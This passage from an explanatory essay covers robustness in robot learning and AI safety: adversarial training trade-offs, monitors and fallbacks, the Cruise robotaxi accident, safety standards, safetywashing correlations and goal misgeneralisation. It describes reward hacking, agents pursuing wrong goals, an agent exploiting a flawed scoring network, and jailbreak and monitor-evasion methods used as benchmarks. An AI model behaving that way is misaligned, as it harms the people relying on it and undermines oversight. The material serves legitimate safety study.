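The 18 errors include both starts and stops. Seven of them came in the two scenarios where the robot was idle. An idle robot can only be switched on, so at least some of those seven must have been unwanted starts. The gesture results are therefore better evidence of a loss of safety than the laser results, even though the laser network had the explicit safety rule.

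Lechner says the ordinary laser network never crashed the robot, and therefore questions the point of adversarial training. But seven scenarios are too few to rule out occasional crashes. A robot that crashed in one run out of 20 would still complete seven runs without a crash about 70 per cent of the time.

He also points out that the timing of errors matters in a robot. The same error rate of 5 per cent could mean one bad image in every 20, which may hardly affect a moving robot, or three consecutive seconds of bad images in every minute, which could cause a crash.

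### Crashes in autumn and at night

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether newer methods had solved the problem. They trained 456 models on driving, gesture recognition and the laser task. The methods included larger networks, smoother internal functions and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

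In the driving task, each model steered a simulated car using camera images. The researchers trained the models on summer and winter roads, then ran each one 100 times in each of four conditions and counted how often the car left the road. Most models with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. After adversarial training with large changes, no model could drive safely even in those two seasons, although the larger network and the vision transformer did better.

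Adversarial training made driving much worse in autumn and at night, especially in autumn, and no adversarially trained model handled either condition well. Both conditions were absent from the training data, and the perturbation set used in training didn't include brown leaves, for example. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, cites a similar finding that adversarial training can reduce image recognition performance on some unfamiliar kinds of images.

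These crashes bear directly on safety, but they cover only driving without attacks. In an invented example, an ordinary model crashes on 1 per cent of normal trips and every attacked trip, while an adversarially trained one crashes on 5 per cent of normal trips and 30 per cent of attacked ones. The adversarially trained model is safer only if attackers target more than about 5.4 per cent of trips. For most robots, attacks are probably much rarer than that, and engineers can also have the robot detect a bad input and slow down instead of trying to resist it.

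On the gesture task, the researchers measured accuracy under attack with changes of up to 8 steps, and ordinary accuracy on 459 new photographs.

| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24 million parameters) | Ordinary | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, up to 4 steps | 77.0% | 68.6% |
| ViT-Small (22 million) | Ordinary | 0.8% | 94.1% |
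| ViT-Small | Adversarial, up to 4 steps, with altered weights | 58.3% | 85.5% |
| ViT-Large (304 million) | Ordinary | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial, up to 8 steps, with altered weights | 89.7% | 88.9% |

"Altered weights" means that the training also disturbs the network's weights in a harmful direction. With this method, the largest vision transformer became far more robust without losing ordinary accuracy. It was still about five percentage points less accurate than the small one with ordinary training, possibly because such a large network is hard to train on about 2,000 photographs.

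On the laser task, larger networks gained only a few points, and none of those with a guarantee reached the 80 per cent accuracy the researchers considered necessary for acceptable performance on the real robot. They concluded that the newer methods helped, but the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness. The driving and laser results support this conclusion, but the largest vision transformer is an exception.

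### Does the trade-off persist in larger models?

The networks in both studies are small by current standards, so we can infer little from their results about how today's models would perform. OpenVLA, for example, has 7 billion parameters. It is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements.

In image recognition, the trade-off remains. Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones in *VanillaBench*. The adversarially trained classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, depending on the images and the changes permitted to them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average loss was 8.5 points. Only two classifiers were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each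 by 0.4 points. The newest classifiers in the comparison date from 2024.

More data may not remove the trade-off. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves, for a simplified network and simplified data, that adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data. Size alone doesn't make models robust either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and finds that more data did very little to help CLIP models, which match images to text, unless the quality of the data was controlled.

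But the trade-off depends on the training method. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a much better balance for vision-language models when training keeps the original network fixed and only adapts it.

Robot models show a similar pattern. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) retrained the part of OpenVLA that processes images so that its output would change little when a disruptive patch appeared in view. In simulation, the average failure rate without a patch rose from 25 to 27 per cent. With a patch of random noise, it fell from 47 to 27 per cent, and with their own adversarial patch, from 100 to 66 per cent. For a robot that often has unfamiliar objects in view, these reductions would be worth the small increase in failures without a patch.

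*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also trained for disturbances in the robot's movements and instructions. The method kept the ordinary loss and added a worst-case term, as safety-domain training does. It raised one model's success rate by an average of 12.6 percentage points across 17 kinds of disturbance. On a real robot arm under four kinds of disturbance, the gain was 30 points when both models had plenty of training examples.

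Standard tests can miss abilities that a model loses when it is trained to be robust. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained a model on images with random changes in colour and brightness to protect it against coloured spotlights. In one set of simulated tasks, its success rate under the worst spotlight they found rose from 0 to 93 per cent, with no drop in normal light. But the model had learned to ignore colour, which it didn't need for those tasks. They then tested a real robot arm on a task that did require colour, picking up either a red or a blue ball as instructed.

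| Training | Success in normal light | Success under the spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Random changes, including hue | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Random changes, with hue fixed | 95.0% | 88.8% |

Keeping the hue fixed removed the trade-off for this model. With a second model, the same method raised success in normal light only from 47.5 to 51.3 per cent, well within the margin of error. The training also used random changes instead of worst-case ones, so it only approximates adversarial training.

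Most of these robot results are success rates, so they have the same limitation as the seven scenarios of 2021. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) proposes measuring how a robot's behaviour changes under disturbance as well as whether it completes the task. In simulation, Watanabe and his colleagues similarly measured how far the arm strayed from its normal path in runs that failed under the spotlight. In the longest tasks, the largest deviation was 115.5 cm without a defence and 64 cm for the model that ignored colour. That model was worse at picking up the right ball but probably less dangerous under attack, although an arm that strays 64 cm can still hit someone.

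## Can a safe machine be built from parts that are not robust?

Robust training is meant to prevent mistakes in a robot's perception, but safety engineers assume that some will still happen and design the rest of the robot so that they rarely hurt anyone. This can work even when no single part is robust, just as a relief valve can keep a thin-walled pressure tank from bursting. It doesn't work when one cause, such as fog, makes both a part and its safeguard fail, so anything the two share needs to be robust.

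### From a hazard to a safety case

*Safety*, the Carnegie Mellon chapter, divides the safety engineer's work into four steps: identify the hazards, trace their causes, plan a mitigation for each hazard, and gather evidence that the mitigations work. Engineers who build a sidewalk delivery robot can begin with reported incidents. *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Anderson and Shumailov, describes a food-delivery robot near the Berkeley campus that suddenly sped up and kept bumping into Shumailov until he stepped off the sidewalk. The engineers would add forcing people into the road to their list of hazards, then rank the list by risk. Rough categories such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are usually enough for this ranking.

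Suppose the team's top-ranked hazard is a robot going too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. Working backwards, they draw a fault tree with two branches, one for excessive speed and one for missed pedestrians, because the hazard occurs only when both happen at once. Worn brakes go under the first branch, a dirty lens under the second, and rain under both.

They also work forwards from each part and ask how its output could be wrong. A detector that misses a person may lead to a collision, and one that reports a person who isn't there may stop the robot halfway across a road. Neither method guarantees a complete list.

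The team could deal with missed pedestrians by capping the robot's speed, adding a distance sensor that stops it in front of any obstacle, and fitting a bumper switch that cuts the motors on contact. None of these measures makes the detector more robust. The speed cap helps even if everything else fails, because a robot moving at 1 m/s hits with a quarter of the energy it would have at 2 m/s. A remote operator might also step in after a collision on a pavement. Anderson and Shumailov say remote intervention won't work for cars in towns, because safety drivers react too slowly even when they are in the vehicle.

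Engineers present the evidence in a safety case, an argument that breaks one large claim into smaller ones. An invented safety case for this robot might claim that the risk of injuring a pedestrian is below the level the city tolerates, for these reasons:

- The robot can stop within the range of its sensors. Evidence: braking tests on dry and wet paving.
- If the detector misses someone, the distance sensor stops the robot. Evidence: trials in which engineers falsify the detector's output.
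- If both fail, the impact is too weak to cause serious injury. Evidence: crash tests at top speed.
- The robot operates only in the conditions covered by these tests. Evidence: records from its first months in service.

The Carnegie Mellon chapter suggests going further than the second trial by feeding deliberate errors into products already in use, so that developers can never rely on the model being right. The National Academies committee cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of this approach because it requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim.

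Field trials alone would take too long to show that a robot is safe. If a robot passes n pedestrians without a collision, its makers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it hits fewer than about 3 in n. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 encounters without a collision, and they might have to start again after a major software update.

### Monitors and cautious fallbacks

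A monitor checks whether a part's output can be trusted. If not, the robot switches to a fallback. The Carnegie Mellon chapter suggests using robustness as a monitor. To do this, the robot's software can slightly blur or tilt the current image and stop relying on the model if its output changes.

The National Academies committee recommends two further monitors. A novelty detector raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data, and a domain detector checks whether the robot is still in the conditions its designers planned for. The robot can respond without stopping completely. For example, if a car's software can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the committee would have the car slow down and move closer, where the cameras may get a better view.

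Anderson and Shumailov apply this idea to attacks. They argue that detecting a manipulated input is much easier than building a model that resists it, so a robot should treat the manipulation as a warning and become more cautious. In their method, the Taboo Trap, designers forbid certain outputs or internal values of a network and train it to avoid them on ordinary inputs. If forbidden values appear in use, the input is probably unlike the training data, and enough of them set off an alarm. Designers can also give each robot a different forbidden set, so an attack developed on one robot may not work on another.

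A model's fragility can be useful, because a model that reacts strongly to tampering can alert the rest of the system. But even rare false alarms are a serious problem when a camera takes many images a second. At 30 images a second, a monitor that raises a false alarm on one image in 10,000 will stop the robot needlessly about every five and a half minutes. Requiring several suspicious images in a row reduces the false alarms but delays the response to real ones.

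Attackers can also exploit a robot's caution. Anderson and Shumailov point out that an image that makes cars stop could cause chaos in city traffic. They use the term "stress jamming" for flooding a place with manipulated inputs so that every robot there falls back to its most cautious behaviour. An attacker can do this by setting off the robots' alarms, without making them misread a sign.

A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, and the committee warns that a novelty detector may therefore miss an object that is new in some other way. For example, a network trained only on standing adults may have learned nothing about posture, so it might not flag a person lying on the ground.

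### One fog, two failures

Suppose a robot's pedestrian detector fails once in 1,000 encounters, and a separate monitor misses 1 in 100 of those failures. If the two are independent, both fail once in 100,000 encounters. Even a mediocre monitor can therefore make the system much safer, which is why safety engineers like to add layers.

Now suppose that fog causes a tenth of the detector's failures, and that whenever it does, it disables the monitor too. If p is the detector's failure rate, s is the share of its failures that fog causes, and m is the monitor's miss rate the rest of the time, the rate at which both fail is

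p × [s + (1 − s) × m] = 0.001 × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01] = 0.000109

This rate is about 1 in 9,200, nearly 11 times what it would be if the failures were independent. Most of these failures happen in fog, so improving the monitor's performance in clear air hardly helps.

| Design | Joint failures per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| Detector and monitor fail independently | 1.0 |
| Fog causes a tenth of the detector's failures and always disables the monitor | 10.9 |
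| The same, but the monitor misses only 1 in 1,000 in clear air | 10.1 |
| The same as the second row, but the monitor works half the time in fog | 5.9 or slightly more |
| The same as the second row, but the detector fails half as often in fog | 5.9 |

Making the monitor ten times better removes less than a tenth of the cases where both parts fail, while making either part more robust to fog removes almost half. Robustness is therefore most useful against conditions that impair several layers, and measuring each part's average performance won't show which conditions those are.

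The average also understates the danger in fog. If 1 per cent of encounters happen in fog, the robot misses 1 pedestrian in 100 there, with no working monitor. The simplest remedy is to keep the robot indoors on foggy days, but that decision can fail for the same reason if the robot judges the fog with the same camera. The committee makes this point about domain detectors, which often rely on sensing that also makes errors. A visibility reading from a weather station would be better, because a dirty lens on the robot's camera can't affect it.

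Two neural networks won't necessarily fail independently either. Anderson and Shumailov note that many adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, so a sticker that fools the detector may also fool a second network with a similar job. Radar or lidar is more likely to fail at different times from a camera, although heavy rain can affect all three.

Engineers are tempted to assume independence because it saves testing. They can confirm a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with about 3,000 clean trials and a miss rate of 1 in 100 with about 300, then multiply the two to get a joint rate of 1 in 100,000. Checking the joint rate directly would take 300,000 trials.

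### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). A filing by Cruise (2024) with the California utilities regulator includes a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise and General Motors commissioned both, so their judgements about blame deserve some caution, but the timings come from the car's recordings.

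A human-driven Nissan hit the woman first, as she crossed against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculates that this was also the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The robotaxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at about 30 km/h.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman. This depends on how quickly the driver would have reacted to the first collision, 2.9 seconds before the second. By Exponent's braking figures, someone who braked within 2.1 seconds would have stopped in time, but Exponent puts the typical reaction time for an unexpected hazard at night at 2 to 3 seconds. The robotaxi's software had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute. It checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's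 path, but it did not consider that they might collide with each other.

The dragging happened after the robotaxi had stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software misclassified the accident as a side impact and began a pull-over manoeuvre with the woman pinned between the wheels. According to Roy (2024), a Reuters journalist, Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged the car's position. As a result, the car drove on instead of making an emergency stop. The woman survived with severe injuries.

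Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a minor scrape, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But if a person is under the car, pulling over is one of the worst things it can do. To choose correctly, the software needed accurate information just after a collision, when its perception of the surroundings was probably poorest.

More robust pedestrian detection might not have helped. A detector can recognise standing people in rain and glare and still fail to locate someone under the car. Engineers doing a hazard analysis could have asked what happens if the car moves with a person beneath it. One possible mitigation is to keep the car still after any collision until a human has checked it. This rule doesn't require the software to locate the person, but it would leave cars blocking the road after every minor collision.

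The accident was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. By the rule used above for field trials, five million miles without such an injury shows only that the injury rate is probably below about one per 1.7 million miles. Those miles also provided no evidence about how the car would behave after hitting a pedestrian.

California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, partly because the state said the company had not disclosed the pull-over manoeuvre. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first briefings, but that Cruise's staff relied on a video to show it to state and federal regulators and did not mention it themselves. Evidence from the field is useful in a safety case only if the people who judge the case receive it. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh,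 2025) quotes Jonathan How, a member of the National Academies committee, who wants companies to report near misses as well as accidents.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting power usually makes a wheeled delivery robot safe, but it makes a walking robot fall over, so an emergency stop button can create a hazard. If a uniform pole 1.7 metres tall topples from upright, its tip hits the floor at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. A humanoid of the same height doesn't fall exactly like a pole, but it is heavy enough to injure anyone it lands on.

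An ISO committee is writing a safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports Carole Franklin's account of the work. Franklin directs standards development at A3, an American automation trade association. The industry couldn't easily agree on what counts as a humanoid, so the committee chose to cover industrial mobile robots that need continuous control to stay upright, including robots with two or four legs and those that balance on wheels. ISO approved the project in May 2025. As of February 2026, the committee had more than 120 experts from 17 countries and aimed to publish the standard in about May 2028.

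A humanoid robot needs some robustness to fail safely. If it detects a fault, it could crouch or sit down, but it needs power, balance sensors and a working controller until it reaches the floor. A dead battery may stop all of these at once. A small reserve battery would remove that shared cause of failure. In a factory, engineers could also keep people out of the area where the robot might fall, which would protect them however badly it balances, but they can't do this on a busy pavement.

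### How road-vehicle standards divide the causes of harm

The main ISO documents for road vehicles distinguish harm that follows a fault from harm that occurs when everything works as designed. The examples below are for a self-driving delivery van.

| Document | Causes of harm it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Faults in electronics and software | A short circuit disables the brakes |
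| ISO 21448 (2022) | Situations beyond the system's abilities, and foreseeable misuse | A working camera can't make out a pedestrian in fog |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) | Errors and shortcomings of AI components | A detector misses wheelchair users because its training images contained very few |

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It overlaps with the other two because an AI component can have a fault or can be inadequate for the situation. Most of what machine-learning researchers call robustness concerns the second kind of failure, since a network that misreads a foggy image is running as its designers built it. The errors that Roy lists in the Cruise accident also look more like inadequacies than faults.

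A sidewalk robot isn't a road vehicle, so its makers can borrow from these documents but don't have to follow them. Standards in other fields can be stricter, and the National Academies committee notes that some explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning.

### From 97 per cent to one error in a billion

The National Academies committee uses error rates to illustrate the gap between machine learning and safety engineering. One of the best image-recognition networks classifies 97.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, while a common requirement for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. At 30 images a second, the network would make nearly one error every second, while a system that just met the requirement would make about one every 13 months.

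The comparison is rough. The 97.0 per cent is the accuracy of EfficientNet, a network from 2019, when an answer is scored as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. Its first guess was right about 84 per cent of the time. But one misclassified image seldom causes an accident, and safety standards are usually expressed in dangerous failures per hour of operation, not per image. The gap is still far too large to close by making networks slightly more accurate, and the committee concludes that current machine-learning methods can't close it alone.

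Extra layers can make up for an unreliable part only if they fail independently. Six independent layers that each fail 3 per cent of the time would all fail in fewer than one in a billion cases. But if just one in 1,000 of the first layer's failures has a cause that also defeats the other five, the joint failure rate is at least 0.03 × 0.001, or 30 in a million, which is 30,000 times too high if the target is one in a billion.

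The committee asks researchers for learned components that stay accurate under a known range of disturbances. It also wants components that report their own uncertainty, detect inputs they cannot handle reliably and let engineers trace their errors. These abilities would help a system limit harm when its components are not robust enough.

The committee also wants researchers to place robustness within a risk framework, which means weighting errors by the harm they do. Suppose detector A misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in clear air and 10 per cent in fog, while detector B misses 2 per cent in both. If 5 per cent of encounters happen in fog, A misses 1.45 per cent overall and B misses 2 per cent. But if a miss in fog does five times as much harm, because the robot brakes later, A's harm score is 3.45 and B's is 2.4. B is safer, although it makes more mistakes. If only 1 per cent of encounters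 happen in fog, A is safer. The committee proposes test collections that state the harm in each scenario and require a model to keep the risk low across a range of scenario frequencies.

A model built for the worst case in that range may be too cautious the rest of the time, so the committee suggests combining several models or switching between them. Using A in clear air and B in fog would lower the harm score to 1.45. But the robot would then have to detect fog reliably, so the switch would be another part that has to be robust.

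Existing methods for proving robustness are of limited help with fog, because they cover small changes to an image and fog usually makes large ones. The National Academies committee adds that researchers mostly test these methods on small image collections. It suggests using generative models to learn how conditions such as bad weather change an image, and then checking networks against those changes.

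The committee also distinguishes robustness from resilience. A robust system performs well under conditions slightly outside the expected ones, while a resilient system can keep working or recover when something unforeseen happens. Machine-learning researchers have begun to test the robustness of individual models but have largely neglected resilience. A car that has trapped a pedestrian underneath it needs resilience, because the situation is far outside ordinary driving conditions.

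## Is robustness part of AI safety?

Most AI safety researchers treat robustness as one part of their field, alongside problems such as giving a machine the right goal and monitoring what it does. Others see it as ordinary engineering that safety depends on, or suspect that many robustness tests only measure how capable a model is. Which view fits best depends largely on which property must hold when conditions change.

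### Where three schemes put robustness

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five problems that can lead to accidents and illustrates them with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a side effect), or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It might throw away someone's phone because nobody can check every decision it makes (scalable oversight), or put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop (safe exploration). The fifth problem is robustness to distributional shift. For example, a routine that works in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

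Robustness would not stop a robot from breaking a vase if its objective gave it no reason to avoid doing so. Amodei and colleagues note that a machine with the wrong objective can do harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Their list of safety problems also leaves out attackers, because it covers only accidents.

In the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini proposed three areas of AI safety: specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, 2018). ICLR's conference page *Safe Machine Learning* uses the same three areas. It defines specification as setting out the system's purpose and robustness as designing the system to withstand perturbations. Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during its use.

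CSET, the Georgetown centre behind ETO's publication counts, uses the same three headings but defines robustness as a guarantee that a system stays "within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings". By that definition, the delivery robot that stops whenever it is uncertain is robust if stopping is harmless.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, name four problems, and their version of robustness is the broadest.

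| Scheme | What robustness covers | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Surroundings that differ from those in training | Side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration |
| DeepMind, 2018 | Perturbations | Specification, which includes side effects and reward hacking, and assurance |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Attackers, unusual situations and extremely rare events | Monitoring, alignment with human values, and systemic safety, such as using machine learning against cyberattacks |

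Researchers define robustness differently. Amodei and colleagues include a cleaning robot's ability to recognise that it is somewhere new, while Hendrycks and colleagues put the detection of unfamiliar inputs under monitoring. They also put the search for backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model, under monitoring, but class other defences against attackers as robustness.

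Hendrycks and colleagues also include what they call competent errors, in which a system remains skilled but uses its skill for the wrong goal. Their example is a digital assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but picks the wrong destination.

### A branch of safety, or a tool it uses?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety researchers should study robustness partly because companies have too little reason to. A self-driving car has to recognise ordinary stop signs before anyone will buy it. It also has to ignore a stop sign on a T-shirt, on the side of a bus or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Each case is rare, so a company gains little by preparing for it, but a mistake could kill someone. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing designed unsafely in order to keep up with competitors, and which crashed twice within five months, killing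 346 people.

Robustness may also be necessary for alignment. Suppose an AI agent chooses its actions using a second network that scores how acceptable each action is to people, and that this network badly overrates one action in 10,000. An agent that compares 10 actions has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding an overrated one, but an agent that compares 100,000 will almost always find one, and will tend to choose it because of its high score. The scoring network therefore has to be robust to the agent's own search, even if nobody is attacking it.

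Someone who regards robustness as a matter of reliability can accept both arguments, since they show only that safety needs robustness. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Pushmeet Kohli, a research team leader at DeepMind, sees making AI robust and reliable as an integral part of building it, just as keeping a bridge standing is part of designing one. The Carnegie Mellon chapter similarly describes robustness as a matter of reliability. Robustness can also serve harmful purposes, since a walking controller that copes with ice is as useful to a robot carrying a bomb as to one carrying medicine.

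Kohli's comparison is about how to organise the work. Engineers could make robustness part of every project and still count it as safety research, as they do with brakes. The walking controller is a stronger argument because it shows that robustness can preserve a skill without making anyone safer. But that argument doesn't apply when robustness preserves a safeguard, since a brake that still works in the rain makes the car safer.

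### Is some robustness just capability?

A car that can't handle unusual stop signs can't do its job, so improving its robustness also makes it more capable. But a person who can survive more poisons isn't noticeably more intelligent. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out both arguments in *Safetywashing* and distrust them equally, so they measured how closely results on safety tests track general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting progress in general capability as progress in safety.

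For language models, they took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including school mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled the tests to the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. The resulting score captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100 per cent when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −100 per cent when one reverses the other. They call anything below 40 per cent low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent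 with one another.

For image recognition, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet and compared 63 adversarially trained networks. In every row below, a higher test score means a more robust model.

| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
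| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes of wording | 45.8% |
| GCG | Harmful requests followed by a computed string of text | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside templates that people wrote to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| PGD | Images with small changes that an attacker has computed | −41.8% |
| TAP | Harmful requests that another language model has reworded | −42.8% |

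The sentence-level changes in AdvGLUE seem to add little to the correlation, which was already 61.7 per cent on the original questions, without typos or distractions.

Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed tests are more likely to track capability than attacks that adapt to the model. This fits the image results, because every network is tested on the same ImageNet-A photographs, while PGD calculates new changes for each network. It fits the language results less well, because the jailbreaks were transfer attacks, developed on one model and then tried on others. A simpler explanation for the language results may be that ANLI requires a correct answer while a jailbreak test requires a refusal, and a more capable model isn't necessarily more likely to refuse. The PGD figure may also partly reflect the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy, since all 63 networks had adversarial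 training.

A robustness test can be relevant to safety even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A car that recognises more ImageNet-A photographs may well hit fewer people. The correlation is also based on rankings, so it doesn't show how much scores differ. If five models, in order of capability, score 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 on a safety test, the correlation is 100 per cent even though the most capable model is hardly safer than the least capable. Ren and colleagues therefore also look at how steeply safety scores rise with capability.

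Their argument is strongest as advice about priorities. If ordinary progress will improve a safety property anyway, safety researchers can do more good by working on something else. But this holds only if the improvement arrives before people start relying on the machine.

### Later measurements

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) provide the closest later check on the jailbreak results in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They put 50 forbidden requests into three jailbreak templates and compared models' resistance with their scores on two knowledge tests. The correlation was 8 per cent for 21 models and 34 per cent (95 per cent interval: 3 to 60 per cent) for an expanded group of 41. Both figures are low by the standard in *Safetywashing*, but they are positive, whereas the earlier ones were negative. This shows that the negative correlation isn't a general rule, but because the models and prompts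 differed, it doesn't show that jailbreak resistance has begun to improve with capability.

Wang and colleagues also show that a small group of models can be misleading. The correlation between two safety tests was −64 per cent across seven models but 2 per cent across 18.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and analysed 48 of them. Several kinds of safety test, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind. Refusal tests were an exception. The results support the general claim in *Safetywashing*, though Desai and colleagues had no separate category for robustness. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measured safety differently, found a correlation of only about 10 per cent between general capability and how safely a model tends to behave.

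The way researchers mark a test also matters. Desai and colleagues found that two tests with the same answer format tended to rank models alike, an effect about twice as strong as that of testing the same concept. This may explain some of the contrast in the table above, because ANLI has fixed answers while a language model judges the jailbreak responses.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

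*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment similar to the example of the assistant that books the wrong flight. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

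The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent could still avoid the obstacles, but it used that skill to run to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin. Training had not distinguished reaching the end from reaching the coin, because both earned the same reward. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials, which suggests that it had simply learned to move right.

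Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which an agent no longer does anything sensible. Their formal test asks which of two explanations makes the agent's path τ more probable. Either the agent is pursuing some goal R, or it is a device that follows rules without any goal. The probability under the first explanation is

p(τ | agent) = the sum, over all possible goals R, of p(τ | R) × η(R)

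where η(R) is how plausible goal R was beforehand. A similar sum over possible devices gives the second probability. If the agent explanation fits better but the reward is low, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal. They checked the definition in a small grid world.

| Behaviour after a change | Probability that the path comes from a goal-directed agent | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 99.99% | Wrong goal |
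| Gets stuck when it starts from a new position | 7% | Lost skill |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 99.99% | None |

This calculation works only in very simple settings, because listing every plausible goal soon becomes impossible. In CoinRun, the researchers had to infer the agent's goal from how it behaved.

A competent agent with the wrong goal can be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes. We can make the condition explicit with a simplified example. Let c be the chance that a robot succeeds at whatever it is trying to do, g the chance that its goal is wrong, H the harm when it achieves a wrong goal, and h the harm when it fails through incompetence. Then

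expected harm = c × g × H + (1 − c) × h

Making a robot more competent increases expected harm only if the chance that its goal is wrong, multiplied by the harm from achieving a wrong goal, is greater than the harm from a clumsy failure. Suppose the goal is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a clumsy failure does 1 unit of harm. If achieving a wrong goal does 50 units, raising the robot's chance of achieving its goal from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces expected harm from 0.75 to 0.55 units. If achieving a wrong goal does 500 units, the same improvement raises expected harm from 3 to 4.6 units. Better skills therefore make most everyday machines safer, but may not do so for a machine powerful enough for a wrong goal to be catastrophic.

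More capable models can also do more harm when they succeed at a task. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that we might judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 could help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 couldn't do.

The CoinRun failure is easy to fix once someone knows about it. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that leads the agent to the coin by training it on the new levels without any reward information from them. The first two fixes require designers to suspect that the coin's position matters. For a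 robot on a real street, designers would have to guess which of thousands of coincidences it might have mistaken for its goal.

The reward in CoinRun was exactly what the designers wanted, so correcting the specification would not have helped. By that reasoning, the agent's failure was a robustness failure, and Langosco and colleagues originally called it an objective robustness failure. But the agent would have passed a robustness test that measured only how well it dodged obstacles.

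### When a refusal has to survive

Researchers usually measure a language model's safety by whether it refuses harmful requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that some now also consider whether the model's answer is helpful, for instance by explaining the refusal. Refusing is a safety behaviour, and it is robust if the model continues to refuse when the wording, language or setting changes.

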